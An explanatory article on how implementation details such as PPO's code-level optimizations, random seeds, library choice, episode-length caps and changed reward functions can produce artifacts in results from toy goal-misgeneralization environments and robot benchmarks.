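# How often results from toy alignment environments rest on implementation artifacts

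## What small alignment environments test, and what an implementation artifact is

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, takes actions in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, after each one. Training adjusts the agent to collect more reward. In deep reinforcement learning the agent is a neural network, so nobody writes its behaviour directly. A designer chooses a reward, an environment and a training method, and then has to test the agent to find out what it has learned to do.

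Researchers in AI alignment study whether AI systems pursue the goals their designers intended. They train agents in toy alignment environments, which are small simulated tasks, such as a maze or a simple platform game, built to show or study an alignment failure. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained to fetch a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a platform game level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end of the level.

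Toy environments are attractive because the researcher controls everything in them. But a finding such as "the agent learned to go right" depends on thousands of lines of code that the researcher wrote or borrowed. A competent programmer could have written many of those lines differently, and the finding might not have held if they had.

### How a reinforcement learning experiment fits together

The code falls into four parts: the environment, the observation pipeline, the training algorithm and the evaluation.

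The environment is the simulated world. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a library that many researchers use as a common interface, and divides an environment into five functions. These generate the starting state, compute the next state from the current state and the agent's action, compute the reward, turn the state into an observation, and decide whether the episode (a single attempt at the task) is over. The first four correspond to parts of the standard mathematical model, the partially observable Markov decision process. Programmers add the fifth, which has no counterpart in that model, for practical reasons.

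The agent never receives the state itself. The observation pipeline usually gives it a picture, and someone had to decide what that picture shows. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the shape, data type, units, normalization and history length of observations among the details a builder should specify. An early release of the platform game CoinRun painted the player's velocity onto the picture. A later release left the velocity out, and the game became much harder, though its rules were the same.

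The training algorithm turns experience into changes in the network. The evaluation code then places the trained agent in test levels and records what it does. A recent maze experiment illustrates how many decisions all this involves. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, generated 8×8 mazes, drew them as 128×128 pixel images, and placed an object with a fixed colour and shape in each. The agent received a reward of +1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other move, and an episode stopped after 200 steps. Each training stage ran for 3 million steps. For the test, they put two objects in the maze, ran 100 episodes for each of 276 possible pairs, and recorded which object the agent reached first, counting separately the episodes in which it reached neither. An evaluator who excluded the episodes in which the agent reached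 neither object would get different percentages from the same agents.

### PPO in outline

Most toy experiments in this area, including Brown and Young's, use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO trains an actor and a critic together. The actor, or policy, gives a probability to each possible action, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from the current state. Training makes an action more probable if it leads to more reward than the critic estimated, which is called a positive advantage, and less probable if it leads to less.

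The danger is overshooting: a large change based on one batch of experience can wreck a policy that was working. PPO guards against this by maximizing

$$L^{CLIP}(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(r_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

where $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage of the action at step $t$, and $r_t(\theta)$ is the probability that the new policy gives to that action divided by the probability that the old policy gave it. With $\epsilon=0.2$, suppose a good action had probability 0.5. Raising it to 0.6 brings the ratio to 1.2, and beyond that point the objective stops growing, so there is nothing to gain from pushing further. The minimum makes the estimate pessimistic: a change that makes things worse still counts in full.

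A training run repeats a loop in which many copies of the environment run in parallel for a fixed number of steps, the program computes advantages, the optimizer makes several passes over the batch, and the new policy replaces the old one. The objective usually also includes a term for the critic's prediction error and a term that rewards randomness in the policy to keep it exploring. Schulman and colleagues tested clipped and unclipped versions on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs each. The clipped version scored 0.82 and the unclipped one −0.39, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Working implementations contain more than the formula, including changes known as code-level optimizations that the original paper barely describes or leaves out.

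### Training on some levels, testing on others

An agent that always plays the same level can memorize a sequence of button presses. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Procgen suite to prevent this. An algorithm generates the levels for each of its 16 games, which include CoinRun, Maze (a mouse looks for cheese) and Heist (the player collects keys to open locks). The standard test of generalization trains an agent on 500 levels and tests it on the full range of levels the generator can produce. Agents did badly on this at first, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they played new levels as well as the ones they had trained on.

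Procgen's makers intended the test levels to be new but to come from the same generator as the training levels. Alignment researchers alter the generator between training and testing, so that something that always held in training no longer holds. This is called testing "out of distribution". Langosco and colleagues first trained on 100,000 levels, reasoning that an agent without varied training would only have memorized action sequences, so its failure would show nothing about goals.

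### Goal misgeneralization and its neighbours

An agent can fail in a new setting in two ways. In goal misgeneralization, it stays competent but pursues a goal other than the one its designers trained it for. In a capability failure, it stops acting competently towards any goal.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When the experimenters flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties. Although the reward was correct throughout, the agent had learned to follow its partner, a proxy goal that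 coincides with the intended goal during training but can diverge from it later. The same repair can also reduce one failure and worsen the other. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that an agent with a better model of its world will probably blunder less, but if it plans towards the wrong goal, it will pursue that goal more competently.

Telling the two apart requires a definition of "acting towards a goal". Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$. One probability, $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)$, measures how well the path fits an agent pursuing some reward, averaged over many candidate rewards. The other, $p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$, measures how well it fits a device, meaning a fixed table from observations to actions. The failure counts as goal misgeneralization if the test reward is low and $p_{\mathrm{agt}}$ is larger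 on average. They tested this on hand-built paths in a small grid. A path leading to the wrong cell had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent's, and a path that mostly wandered had a probability of 0.0674. They acknowledge that the calculation becomes intractable in larger environments, so in practice researchers infer the goal by watching where the agent goes. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent still be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, and a borderline case could meet one definition but not the other.

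All of this concerns behaviour, whereas inner alignment was first defined for systems with a particular internal structure. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* for the question of whether the objective a trained system pursues matches its training objective. They had in mind mesa-optimizers, which are trained networks that themselves run a search, comparing possible plans or outputs and selecting those that score well on an objective represented inside the network. A system can produce a result without searching for it, as a bottle cap does when it keeps water in a bottle. Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, confines "inner alignment" to mesa-optimizers and calls the broader problem objective robustness. Other writers use "inner alignment" more loosely, applying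 it to any agent that pursues the wrong objective. On either usage, goal misgeneralization can happen without any search inside the network, and Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

### What counts as an implementation artifact

An implementation artifact is a result, or part of one, that depends on a detail of code or setup that the stated claim does not mention and that another competent builder could have chosen differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "artifact" in experimental science sometimes means a result that is not a manifestation of the natural phenomenon. That sense is hard to apply to toy environments because people made everything in them, so the definition here is based on the claim instead.

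The same run can therefore be an artifact under one description and a sound finding under another. The claim "this network, given 64×64 pictures, heads for the corner" still holds if larger pictures change the outcome, but the broader claim "reinforcement learning agents prefer corners to objects" does not. The word "competent" also matters, because setting the learning rate to zero would eliminate every result in the field and teach us nothing.

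An invented example helps separate artifacts from several things that resemble them. A builder makes a nine-by-nine grid in which the agent starts in the middle of the left-hand column and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a flag within 15 moves. The flag stands in one of the two right-hand corners. Each corner is 12 moves from the start and 8 moves from the other, so the agent doesn't have time to try both. The builder wants the flag to switch corners at random so that the agent has to look for it. She numbers the corners 0 (top) and 1 (bottom) and writes `randrange(1)`, thinking of 1 as the highest number she wants. Python's `randrange` never returns its upper limit, so she should have written `randrange(2)`. Her code returns 0 every time, which puts the flag in the top corner in every training episode.

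For the test she places the flag at positions all over the grid, and the agent still goes to the top right corner. Her paper incorrectly reports that agents learn a place and ignore the object *even when the object moves during training*, which would be a striking discovery if it were true.

The off-by-one error is a bug because the code does something its author did not intend. Someone could find it by reading the line or by printing the flag's position for a few dozen episodes.

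Suppose instead that the builder wanted the flag in the top corner, wrote `corner = 0`, and mentioned in her paper only that the flag "stands in a corner". This is an undocumented choice. The training episodes are the same as before, and so is the agent if the seed is the same, but here only the paper needs fixing.

In both versions, going to the flag and going to the top right corner earn the same reward throughout training. This is underspecification, meaning that several policies fit the training task equally well, so something other than the task determines which one the agent learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish it from cases where the unwanted solution scores better in training, such as a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged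 cancerous. The bug caused the underspecification in the grid, but deliberate design can cause it just as easily. The grid lacks episodes in which the two goals lead to different places, which *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls proxy-distinguishing situations. Correcting the line supplies them for this pair of goals only, so if the flag is always red, the agent may still have learned to pursue red things.

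When two solutions earn the same reward in training, an inductive bias often determines which one the network learns. An inductive bias is the tendency of a network and its training method to learn some solutions before others. Perhaps this network learns to "go up and right" long before it can tell a flag from the floor, and by then it already earns full reward. A network that started with a flag detector might learn to go to the flag instead. An inductive bias isn't a mistake, and it may be exactly what the experimenter wants to study, but it produces an implementation artifact when the claim about the result doesn't mention the network.

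A result can also depend on luck. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights. Say the builder trains ten agents that differ only in their seeds, and seven go to the corner while three go to the flag. If she had trained just one, she would have reported whichever behavior she happened to get. D'Amour and colleagues found that pipelines identical except for the seed can produce models with different shortcuts. The seed is technically a setup detail under the definition, but it is worth treating separately because researchers can detect a lucky seed with a few more runs but not by reading the code.

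### Existence, direction and cause

How much damage any of this does depends on what the builder claims.

An existence claim is a claim that a failure can happen. One well-checked case is enough to support it, and it can hold despite some implementation errors. The agent in the faulty grid had a correct reward and could still navigate, but it walked to the wrong place. That is a good example of goal misgeneralization even without the sentence about the moving flag. An error in the reward or evaluation code would be far worse. If the test program drew the flag in one cell and gave the reward in another, an agent that correctly went to the flag would score zero and look misaligned.

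A direction claim is that the failure tends to go a particular way, such as to the corner rather than the flag. It needs a rate, which can't be estimated from one agent. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare agents to laboratory rats. A single trained agent is one rat, an algorithm with all its settings fixed is a subspecies, and an algorithm with its settings left open is a species. Agents within a subspecies still vary because they start with different weights and then have different experiences. By training agents with ten seeds, the builder learns about her subspecies. To write "PPO agents prefer places to objects", which is a claim about the species, she also needs to test other networks, picture sizes and grids, any of which might change the preference.

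A cause claim is that a particular thing brings about the failure, and testing it requires an intervention. Patterson and colleagues separate demonstrations, which show what is possible, from scientific studies, which test a falsifiable hypothesis and control for confounding effects. Cause claims belong with the studies. If the builder corrects `randrange`, retrains with the same ten seeds and finds that no agent ignores the flag any more, she has good evidence that the fixed flag was a cause, but she has not shown that the network's tendency to learn locations was also one. To show that, she would have to train a second network on the uncorrected grid and hold everything else constant, which is difficult. If the second network comes with a different PPO library, many unlisted details change too. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025)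 reports a replication in which treating implementations as interchangeable was enough to flip the outcome.

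## How training code changes results: the evidence from PPO

Researchers began to worry about code in reinforcement learning when they couldn't reproduce each other's scores. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) tried to measure how much of a score comes from the algorithm and how much from everything around it. They trained four algorithms, including PPO and its predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), on simulated robots. They mostly used Hopper, a one-legged robot that falls over easily, and HalfCheetah, a more stable two-legged runner. They ran each setting five times with different seeds and compared the returns (the total reward in an episode) after 2 million steps.

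Three versions of TRPO were in use at the time. With the same network and settings, TRPO scored 1939 on HalfCheetah in its inventors' code, 834 in the rllab library and 205 in OpenAI's Baselines library. The ranking changed on Hopper, where the Baselines version did about as well as the original (2828 and 2674) and rllab's came last with 1303.

The choice of TRPO implementation can affect how far a new algorithm appears to beat TRPO. On HalfCheetah, the Baselines version of PPO scored 2201, almost 2000 points more than the TRPO in the same library. Its lead over the original TRPO code was only 262 points, which is less than the standard error of PPO's own score (323).

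The random seed also affected results. Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' averages differed significantly (p = 0.0016). There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and some will produce larger differences than others, so this result shows that such a split can happen but not how often. Still, some papers at the time averaged fewer than five runs.

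*GzDRL* (2026) found the same for PPO under tighter control, using a hovering task in a robot simulator. Five runs with the same seed gave matching learning curves, while five with different seeds gave widely varying ones, even though the hardware, the environment's own seed and every other setting stayed fixed. The variation therefore came from the seed, not from other randomness in the computation.

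### The nine changes inside PPO

Henderson and colleagues showed that codebases differ but did not trace the difference to particular lines. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced it for PPO and TRPO in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020).

TRPO guards against overshooting by explicitly limiting the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old policy and the new one. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The policies within the limit form the "trust region". PPO replaces the KL limit, which takes a lot of computation to enforce, with clipping. PPO also tends to score higher than TRPO, and most people credited clipping for this.

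When Engstrom and colleagues compared the PPO paper with the standard code in Baselines, they found nine code-level optimizations.

| Code-level optimization | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Value clipping | Limits how far the critic's estimates move in one round of training |
| Reward scaling | Divides each reward by a running measure of spread |
| Orthogonal initialization | Draws the initial weights in a special way, with a different scale for each layer |
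| Learning rate annealing | Shrinks the optimizer's steps as training goes on (for some tasks) |
| Reward clipping | Cuts rewards off at a fixed range, usually −5 to 5 or −10 to 10 |
| Observation normalization | Rescales observations to mean 0 and variance 1 |
| Observation clipping | Cuts observations off at a fixed range, usually −10 to 10 |
| Tanh activations | Uses the hyperbolic tangent function between the network's layers |
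| Gradient clipping | Shrinks an update whose overall size exceeds 0.5 |

Value clipping and reward scaling need a closer look, because their names hide what they do. The PPO paper trains the critic to minimize the squared error $(V_{\theta_t}-V_{targ})^2$, where $V_{\theta_t}$ is the critic's current estimate and $V_{targ}$ is the target computed from experience. The code minimizes this instead:

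$$L^V=\max\left[(V_{\theta_t}-V_{targ})^2,\ \left(\mathrm{clip}(V_{\theta_t},\,V_{\theta_{t-1}}-\varepsilon,\,V_{\theta_{t-1}}+\varepsilon)-V_{targ}\right)^2\right]$$

Suppose the critic's previous estimate was 5, the target is 8 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. Once the new estimate rises above 5.2, the clipped estimate stays at 5.2 and its squared error stays at $(5.2-8)^2=7.84$. The loss takes the larger of the clipped and unclipped errors, which here is the clipped one. Because that error is constant, its gradient is zero, and it stops moving the estimate toward 8 in this round. The limit of 0.2 is in the same units as the reward, so multiplying every reward by 100 makes the limit 100 times tighter relative to the rewards.

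Reward scaling keeps a discounted running sum of rewards and divides each new reward by the standard deviation of that sum so far:

$$R_t=\gamma R_{t-1}+r_t,\qquad \tilde{r}_t=\frac{r_t}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_t)}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which was 0.99 in these experiments. The size of the reward the training algorithm receives depends on how often the agent finds it. If a reward of 1 turns up at random on one step in a thousand, the standard deviation settles near 0.22 and the algorithm receives about 4.5. If it turns up on one step in twenty, the algorithm receives about 0.65.

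Reward clipping can change the ratios between rewards, whereas scaling preserves them at any given moment. If an environment gives a reward of 1 for a small prize and 50 for a large one, clipping rewards at 10 makes the large prize worth only ten small ones. A reader who knows only the environment's published rewards would then be wrong about the rewards the agent trained on.

### Switching the changes on and off

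An ablation of all nine optimizations would need 512 combinations. Engstrom and colleagues had enough computing power for the first four in the table, which give $2^4=16$ combinations. They trained PPO with each combination on two simulated robots, Walker2d and Humanoid, using five seeds at each of several learning rates. They then kept the best learning rate for each combination, which left 80 agents per robot. Choosing the rate separately for each combination matters, since with a fixed rate an optimization could look useful only because the rate happened to suit it.

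Reward scaling, initialization and annealing each shifted the scores substantially, and PPO's best scores needed all three. Value clipping did not make that list.

The next experiment tested whether PPO's advantage over TRPO came from the algorithm or from these extras. It compared PPO, TRPO, PPO-M ("minimal"), which is PPO without the extras, and TRPO+, which is TRPO with them. Each score below is an average over at least 80 agents.

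| Program | Extras? | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO-M | No | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| TRPO+ | Yes | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| TRPO | No | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |

To find the effect of the algorithm on Walker2d, hold the extras fixed and switch between PPO and TRPO. To find the effect of the code, hold the algorithm fixed and switch the extras. There are two ways to do each, and Engstrom and colleagues took the larger difference:

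$$\text{algorithm effect}=\max(|3292-3050|,\ |2735-2791|)=\max(242,\,56)=242$$

$$\text{code effect}=\max(|3292-2735|,\ |3050-2791|)=\max(557,\,259)=557$$

These measures are called "average" improvements, although each is the larger of two differences. Averaging the two differences instead gives 149 for the algorithm and 408 for the code, so the code still has the larger effect. On Hopper, the algorithm effect is 99 and the code effect is a little over 420.

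Their stronger claim, that the extras account for *most* of PPO's gain over TRPO, depends on the order in which the table's comparisons are made. On Walker2d, PPO beats plain TRPO by 501 points. If the algorithm is switched first, the score falls by 56 and the extras then add 557, which is more than the whole gain. If the extras are added to TRPO first, they bring 259 points, about half the gain, and the switch to PPO brings the other 242. The order matters because the extras help PPO more than they help TRPO, and when two causes interact like this, there is no single correct way to divide the gain between them.

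On Humanoid, PPO beats TRPO by 806 to 586 when each is run as its inventors released it, but TRPO+ beats PPO with a score of 1030. Their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (979 to 1083 for TRPO+ and 785 to 827 for PPO). TRPO+ did have a tuning advantage, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for its best combination of extras, whereas PPO had to use the Baselines set. They also gave TRPO+ a schedule for its KL limit, as a counterpart to annealing. So the result doesn't establish that TRPO is the better algorithm for Humanoid, but it does contradict the claim that PPO is better because of clipping.

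They also removed clipping and kept the extras, again choosing the best combination. This version scored 2867 on Walker2d, 2371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid, higher than PPO-M on all three robots. It matched full PPO on Humanoid but trailed it by 425 points on Walker2d, so clipping probably still helped there. In the original PPO experiments, the unclipped version did worse than a random policy. Tuning may explain the difference, because the unclipped agents here used policy learning rates five to eight times smaller than PPO's, and small steps, like clipping, help avoid overshooting.

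### Why clipping does not keep the policy close

It may seem odd that PPO can do without the part that defines it. But clipping restrains the policy less than the formula suggests.

Each round of training starts with the new policy equal to the old one, so every probability ratio is exactly 1, which is within the permitted range. The first step is therefore the same as it would be without clipping. If the gradient is large or the learning rate is high, that step can move a ratio from 1 to 1.5 when the limit is 1.2. Clipping then removes that sample's contribution to the update, which stops the sample from pushing the ratio further out but does not bring the ratio back within the limit.

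Updates from other samples can still move a ratio that is already outside the range. A neural network uses the same weights in every situation, so an update that makes "go right" more likely in one part of a maze can make it more likely elsewhere. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) proved that such a ratio moves further out whenever the overall update points the wrong way for that sample. This condition held for 25% to 45% of the million samples they checked, depending on the task. Ratios rose above 4 on almost every task, although the nominal limit was 1.2.

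In *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022) found ratios from 0.007 to 4.48 on a four-legged robot task, although the clipping limits were 0.9 and 1.1. The ratios drifted further as the optimizer made more passes over each batch. When the researchers dropped clipping and instead stopped the passes once the ratios' average distance from 1 grew too large, the resulting algorithm beat PPO on many robot tasks. So the number of passes, an ordinary setting, accounts for some of the effect that people credit to the clipping formula.

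Even if every ratio stays within the clipping range, the new policy can still be far from the old one, because clipping applies only to the action taken. Suppose a policy gives three actions the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the agent takes the first. The new policy could leave that action at 0.5, raise the second to 0.5 and lower the third to 0. The ratio is then exactly 1, but the KL divergence from old to new is infinite because the new policy never takes an action that the old one took a fifth of the time.

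Engstrom and colleagues measured the average KL divergence while agents trained on Humanoid. Well-tuned PPO, PPO-M and TRPO all kept it under control, though all three exceeded the limit on ratios. The divergence kept rising through training in PPO-M, but in full PPO it peaked about halfway and then fell. Both programs use the same clipping formula, so the extra optimizations in full PPO's code changed how the policy moved through training as well as its final score.

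Clipping also limits probability increases more tightly for rare actions than for common ones. With $\epsilon=0.2$, an action with probability 0.5 can reach 0.6 before the limit applies, while an action with probability 0.01 can reach only 0.012. *BandPO* (2026) treats this as a current problem in training language models, because it cuts off learning about rare actions that turn out to be good.

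### A larger ablation, and some disagreements

Testing four switches on two robots covers only a small part of PPO's details. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) built one program with more than 50 adjustable choices and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. They sorted the choices into eight groups, such as network design or normalization, and randomly varied the choices in one group at a time while keeping the rest at good default values. They ran each configuration with three seeds and used a score that favoured fast learning. For each choice, they then looked at how well the better configurations did.

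Making the initial weights in the policy's last layer 100 times smaller, so that the untrained agent acts almost the same whatever it observes, raised scores on Humanoid by 66%. This was one of the largest effects, yet papers rarely mention this detail. Observation normalization was crucial on every robot except Hopper. PPO's formula did better than the alternatives on four of the five robots and was among the best on the fifth. TRPO was not one of those alternatives, so this doesn't contradict Engstrom and colleagues, but it is a reason not to conclude that only the extras matter.

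Value clipping *hurt* performance, whatever its limit. That fits the earlier ablation, in which value clipping was not among the extras that PPO's best scores needed. Some other findings conflict with earlier ones:

- Annealing gave very small gains outside one robot, where it added 15%. Engstrom and colleagues had found it necessary for PPO's best scores.
- Tanh was the best activation function and ReLU, a common alternative, was the worst. Henderson and colleagues had found that ReLU or a variant of it usually did best.
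- Rescaling the critic's targets clearly hurt on Walker2d, where Engstrom and colleagues had found that a related kind of scaling helped.

Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest a reason for the last conflict. They had switched value clipping off in that experiment, and scaling may help only when it is on. This is plausible because, as the worked example above shows, rescaling changes how tight a clip of 0.2 is. They also warn that changing one choice while holding fixed the choices it interacts with can give misleading results. Whether annealing matters, for example, may depend on the rest of the program.

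### Five libraries and 56 games

Most researchers import PPO from a library instead of writing it themselves, and papers tend to treat the libraries as equivalent. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues tested that assumption in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*. They ran five PPO libraries with the same settings and compared the results, a method software engineers call differential testing. They trained five agents per game with each library on 56 Atari games, for a total of 1400 agents and about 10,000 hours of GPU time.

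In three libraries (Baselines, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL), half of the agents outscored a professional human tester. In the other two, RLlib and Tianshou, fewer than 15% did. RLlib's developers had not explained their library's low scores, and the experimenters may have misconfigured it. Tianshou's developers later traced their library's low scores to a misleading code example in their repository. A researcher who copied that example would have ended up with the same weak PPO and might have published a comparison against it.

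Across all games, the three good libraries performed about equally, but they differed significantly on nine individual games. Some of those nine differences may be due to chance, because 56 tests at the 5% level should produce about three false positives. Others are far too large to be due to chance. On Atlantis, agents from Baselines averaged about 2.09 million points, compared with 0.88 million and 0.95 million for the other two libraries.

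The difference on Atlantis came from a limit on episode length, not from PPO's formula. Baselines ran the games through the Gym library, which by default let episodes continue past 108,000 frames. Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL used Gym's successor, Gymnasium, which stopped them at 108,000. When Hundal and colleagues gave Baselines the same cap, its Atlantis score fell to 0.85 million, and its average on Double Dunk rose from −13.4 to −3.0, similar to the others. The cap removed the significant differences on three of the nine games.

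They also removed two other possible causes, differences in how the libraries clip gradients and how they average them across processes, but the discrepancies remained. Developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL then pointed to two more inconsistencies, in value clipping and in the handling of timeouts, that might explain the discrepancies in the remaining six games.

To see whether any of this could change a published conclusion, Hundal and colleagues repeated part of a 2017 study that recommended settings for Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), another algorithm for controlling robots. They used HalfCheetah and the study's own settings, but with the Stable Baselines3 implementation of DDPG. The original study had found that the largest of three networks, unscaled rewards, and a batch size of 128 worked best. Only the batch size result held up. The largest network was no better than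 a medium-sized one, and reward scaling made no clear difference.

Two of the three conclusions changed from a clear winner to a tie, and none reversed. With five agents per setting, the experiment could have missed a real difference. Even so, someone who followed the original advice with this library would have had no reason to expect the promised benefit.

Hundal and colleagues found 23 papers, published between 2017 and 2024, that assumed implementations were interchangeable. Some treated a different version of an algorithm as the original, and others switched between two versions within one set of experiments. The search selected papers that mentioned at least two popular libraries, so the count doesn't show how common the assumption is in general. The 23 papers' results may still be correct, but those with narrow margins are most worth rerunning.

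### Scores are not goals

All of these studies measured reward, rankings by reward, or the size of policy updates. None tested which goal an agent had learned, and reward can be a poor guide to that. For example, Henderson and colleagues showed that in Swimmer, a simulated robot in water, a return of about 130 looks like successful learning on a graph, but the robot can earn it by curling up and flailing without really swimming. They recommended publishing videos of agents alongside the scores.

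In an underspecified maze, agents with different goals can have identical training scores, so the 557 points that the extras add on Walker2d are not evidence that the extras change a maze agent's goal.

The extras in PPO implementations could plausibly influence which goal an agent learns when the task is underspecified. They affect the initial weights, the scale of the observations, and the size of early updates compared with late ones. If a network learns "go to the corner" first and learning-rate annealing then shrinks its later updates, it may have less chance to learn anything else.

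There is also a decent argument that training code details matter less in toy mazes than on the robots. Many of the effects above concern how fast an agent learns a difficult physical skill. In an easy maze, agents may reach full reward with any sensible settings, and if places are much easier for the network to learn than objects, that bias could outweigh everything else.

The goal misgeneralization literature doesn't establish whether PPO's implementation details affect the goal an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues used PPO in all their environments, normally for 200 million steps, so their results can't isolate the effect of those details. There doesn't seem to be a published study that varies them and measures the learned goal on levels changed from training, though one may exist.

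*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* comes closest to showing how training code changes results. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues kept PPO as the update rule and varied how the program chose training levels. In one maze, the cheese was in the corner in all but 1% of the available levels. Agents trained on randomly drawn levels learned to go to the corner, but agents trained more often on levels where they fell furthest short of the best possible score learned to go to the cheese. The method of choosing levels therefore changed the learned goal while the maze and the reward stayed the same. But it did so by showing agents more levels where the two goals diverge, which initialization and annealing don't do. Training length, a more ordinary detail, had a much weaker effect. In a maze with cheese and a dish, training on random levels for substantially longer made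 agents only slightly more likely to learn the intended goal.

A time limit can matter more, because it can change what agents pursue. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples while monsters chased them, with shields available for protection. Agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes, because the short episodes ended before the agents had experienced a world without monsters. Raising the limit to 100 steps was enough to fix this. Episode length is the same kind of setting as the 108,000-frame cap in Atari.

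The missing experiment would test whether PPO's implementation details change which goal an agent learns, and existing work already provides both parts of it. Engstrom and colleagues provide sixteen combinations of four such details. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures preferences by testing PPO agents with different seeds on the same 1,000 unseen levels and recording which of two objects each agent picks up first. Training ten seeds for each combination would take 160 agents. If they all headed for the corner, the claim that PPO agents learn to go to the corner would at least not depend on these four details. If switching off learning-rate annealing changed the preference, the claim would have to mention annealing.

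## How environment code changes results: rewards, episode endings and versions

An environment's code determines which events earn reward, when an episode ends and how much episodes differ from one another. Papers usually give only the environment's name, such as "Hopper" or "Meta-World". For some heavily used benchmarks, papers that give the same name have used different tasks, though readers assume the tasks were the same.

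### Two sets of rewards under one name

Meta-World is a benchmark of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as closing a drawer or moving an object to a target. Researchers use it to train one agent on either ten tasks (MT10) or all fifty (MT50) at once, and score the agent by the percentage of test episodes in which it succeeds.

*Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta-World's original reward functions, V1, had been replaced at some point by a new set, V2, without documentation. On the pick-and-place task, the per-step reward under V1 starts slightly below zero and is about 1200 once the arm succeeds. Under V2, it stays between 0 and 10.

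Reward scale can affect success rates, even though they don't count reward, because the agent's critic has to predict future reward on every task with the same network. Suppose one task gives rewards of up to 1200 per step and another up to 10, and the critic is 10% off on both. The errors are 120 and 1, and the squared errors, which training minimizes, are 14,400 and 1. Almost every adjustment to the network then improves predictions for the first task. V2 keeps the tasks on similar scales, and all the multi-task methods that McLean and colleagues tested succeeded more often with it.

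They ran three of these methods, Soft Modularization, PaCo and MOORE, with both sets of rewards, using ten seeds each. The methods use different network designs to share what the agent learns between tasks. The table gives success rates on MT10, including the published scores, which come from the side-by-side comparison in the 2024 paper that introduced MOORE.

| Method | Published score (%) | Rewards behind it | Rerun with V1 (%) | Rerun with V2 (%) |
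|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | V1 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | V2 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | V2 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

MOORE's published score is 16.9 points higher than Soft Modularization's, but Soft Modularization was scored with the harder V1 rewards. When all three methods use the same rewards, Soft Modularization leads by 10 points with V1 and by 1.7 points with V2, though the smaller lead may be noise. Anyone who copied the old score into a new table credited the newer designs with an improvement that came from the rewards.

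The 47-point gap between PaCo's two reruns, 73.6% with V2 rewards and 26.2% without them, is a safer measure of the rewards' effect than the more dramatic fall from 85.4% to 26.2%, because only the rewards changed between the reruns. The 85.4% is PaCo's published score, which was obtained on V2 and so should be compared with 73.6%. *Meta-World+* also gives the published score as 71.6% in another table, which would make the V2 rerun a close match. Even the 47-point gap may partly reflect tuning, because McLean and colleagues took each method's settings from its original paper, and PaCo's settings were for V2.

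They could not reproduce a fourth method, PCGrad, at all. Its published score on MT10 was 90%, and they got 70.5%. They suspect that its inventors used an early version of Meta-World that no longer exists.

The effect of the rewards depended on the algorithm. MAML, which learns starting weights that adapt quickly to new tasks, had statistically indistinguishable results with the two sets. RL², which receives past rewards as part of its input, did much worse with the V1 rewards.

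V1's rewards could also have affected how the arm moved. Its designers started with a reward for a fixed sequence of movements, including raising the gripper high enough to clear any wall, and then removed steps to suit other tasks. On some tasks, maximizing the resulting reward never produced a high success rate. An agent that earned a high V1 reward without finishing such a task might appear to have learned the wrong goal. This would be reward misspecification rather than goal misgeneralization, which requires a correct reward.

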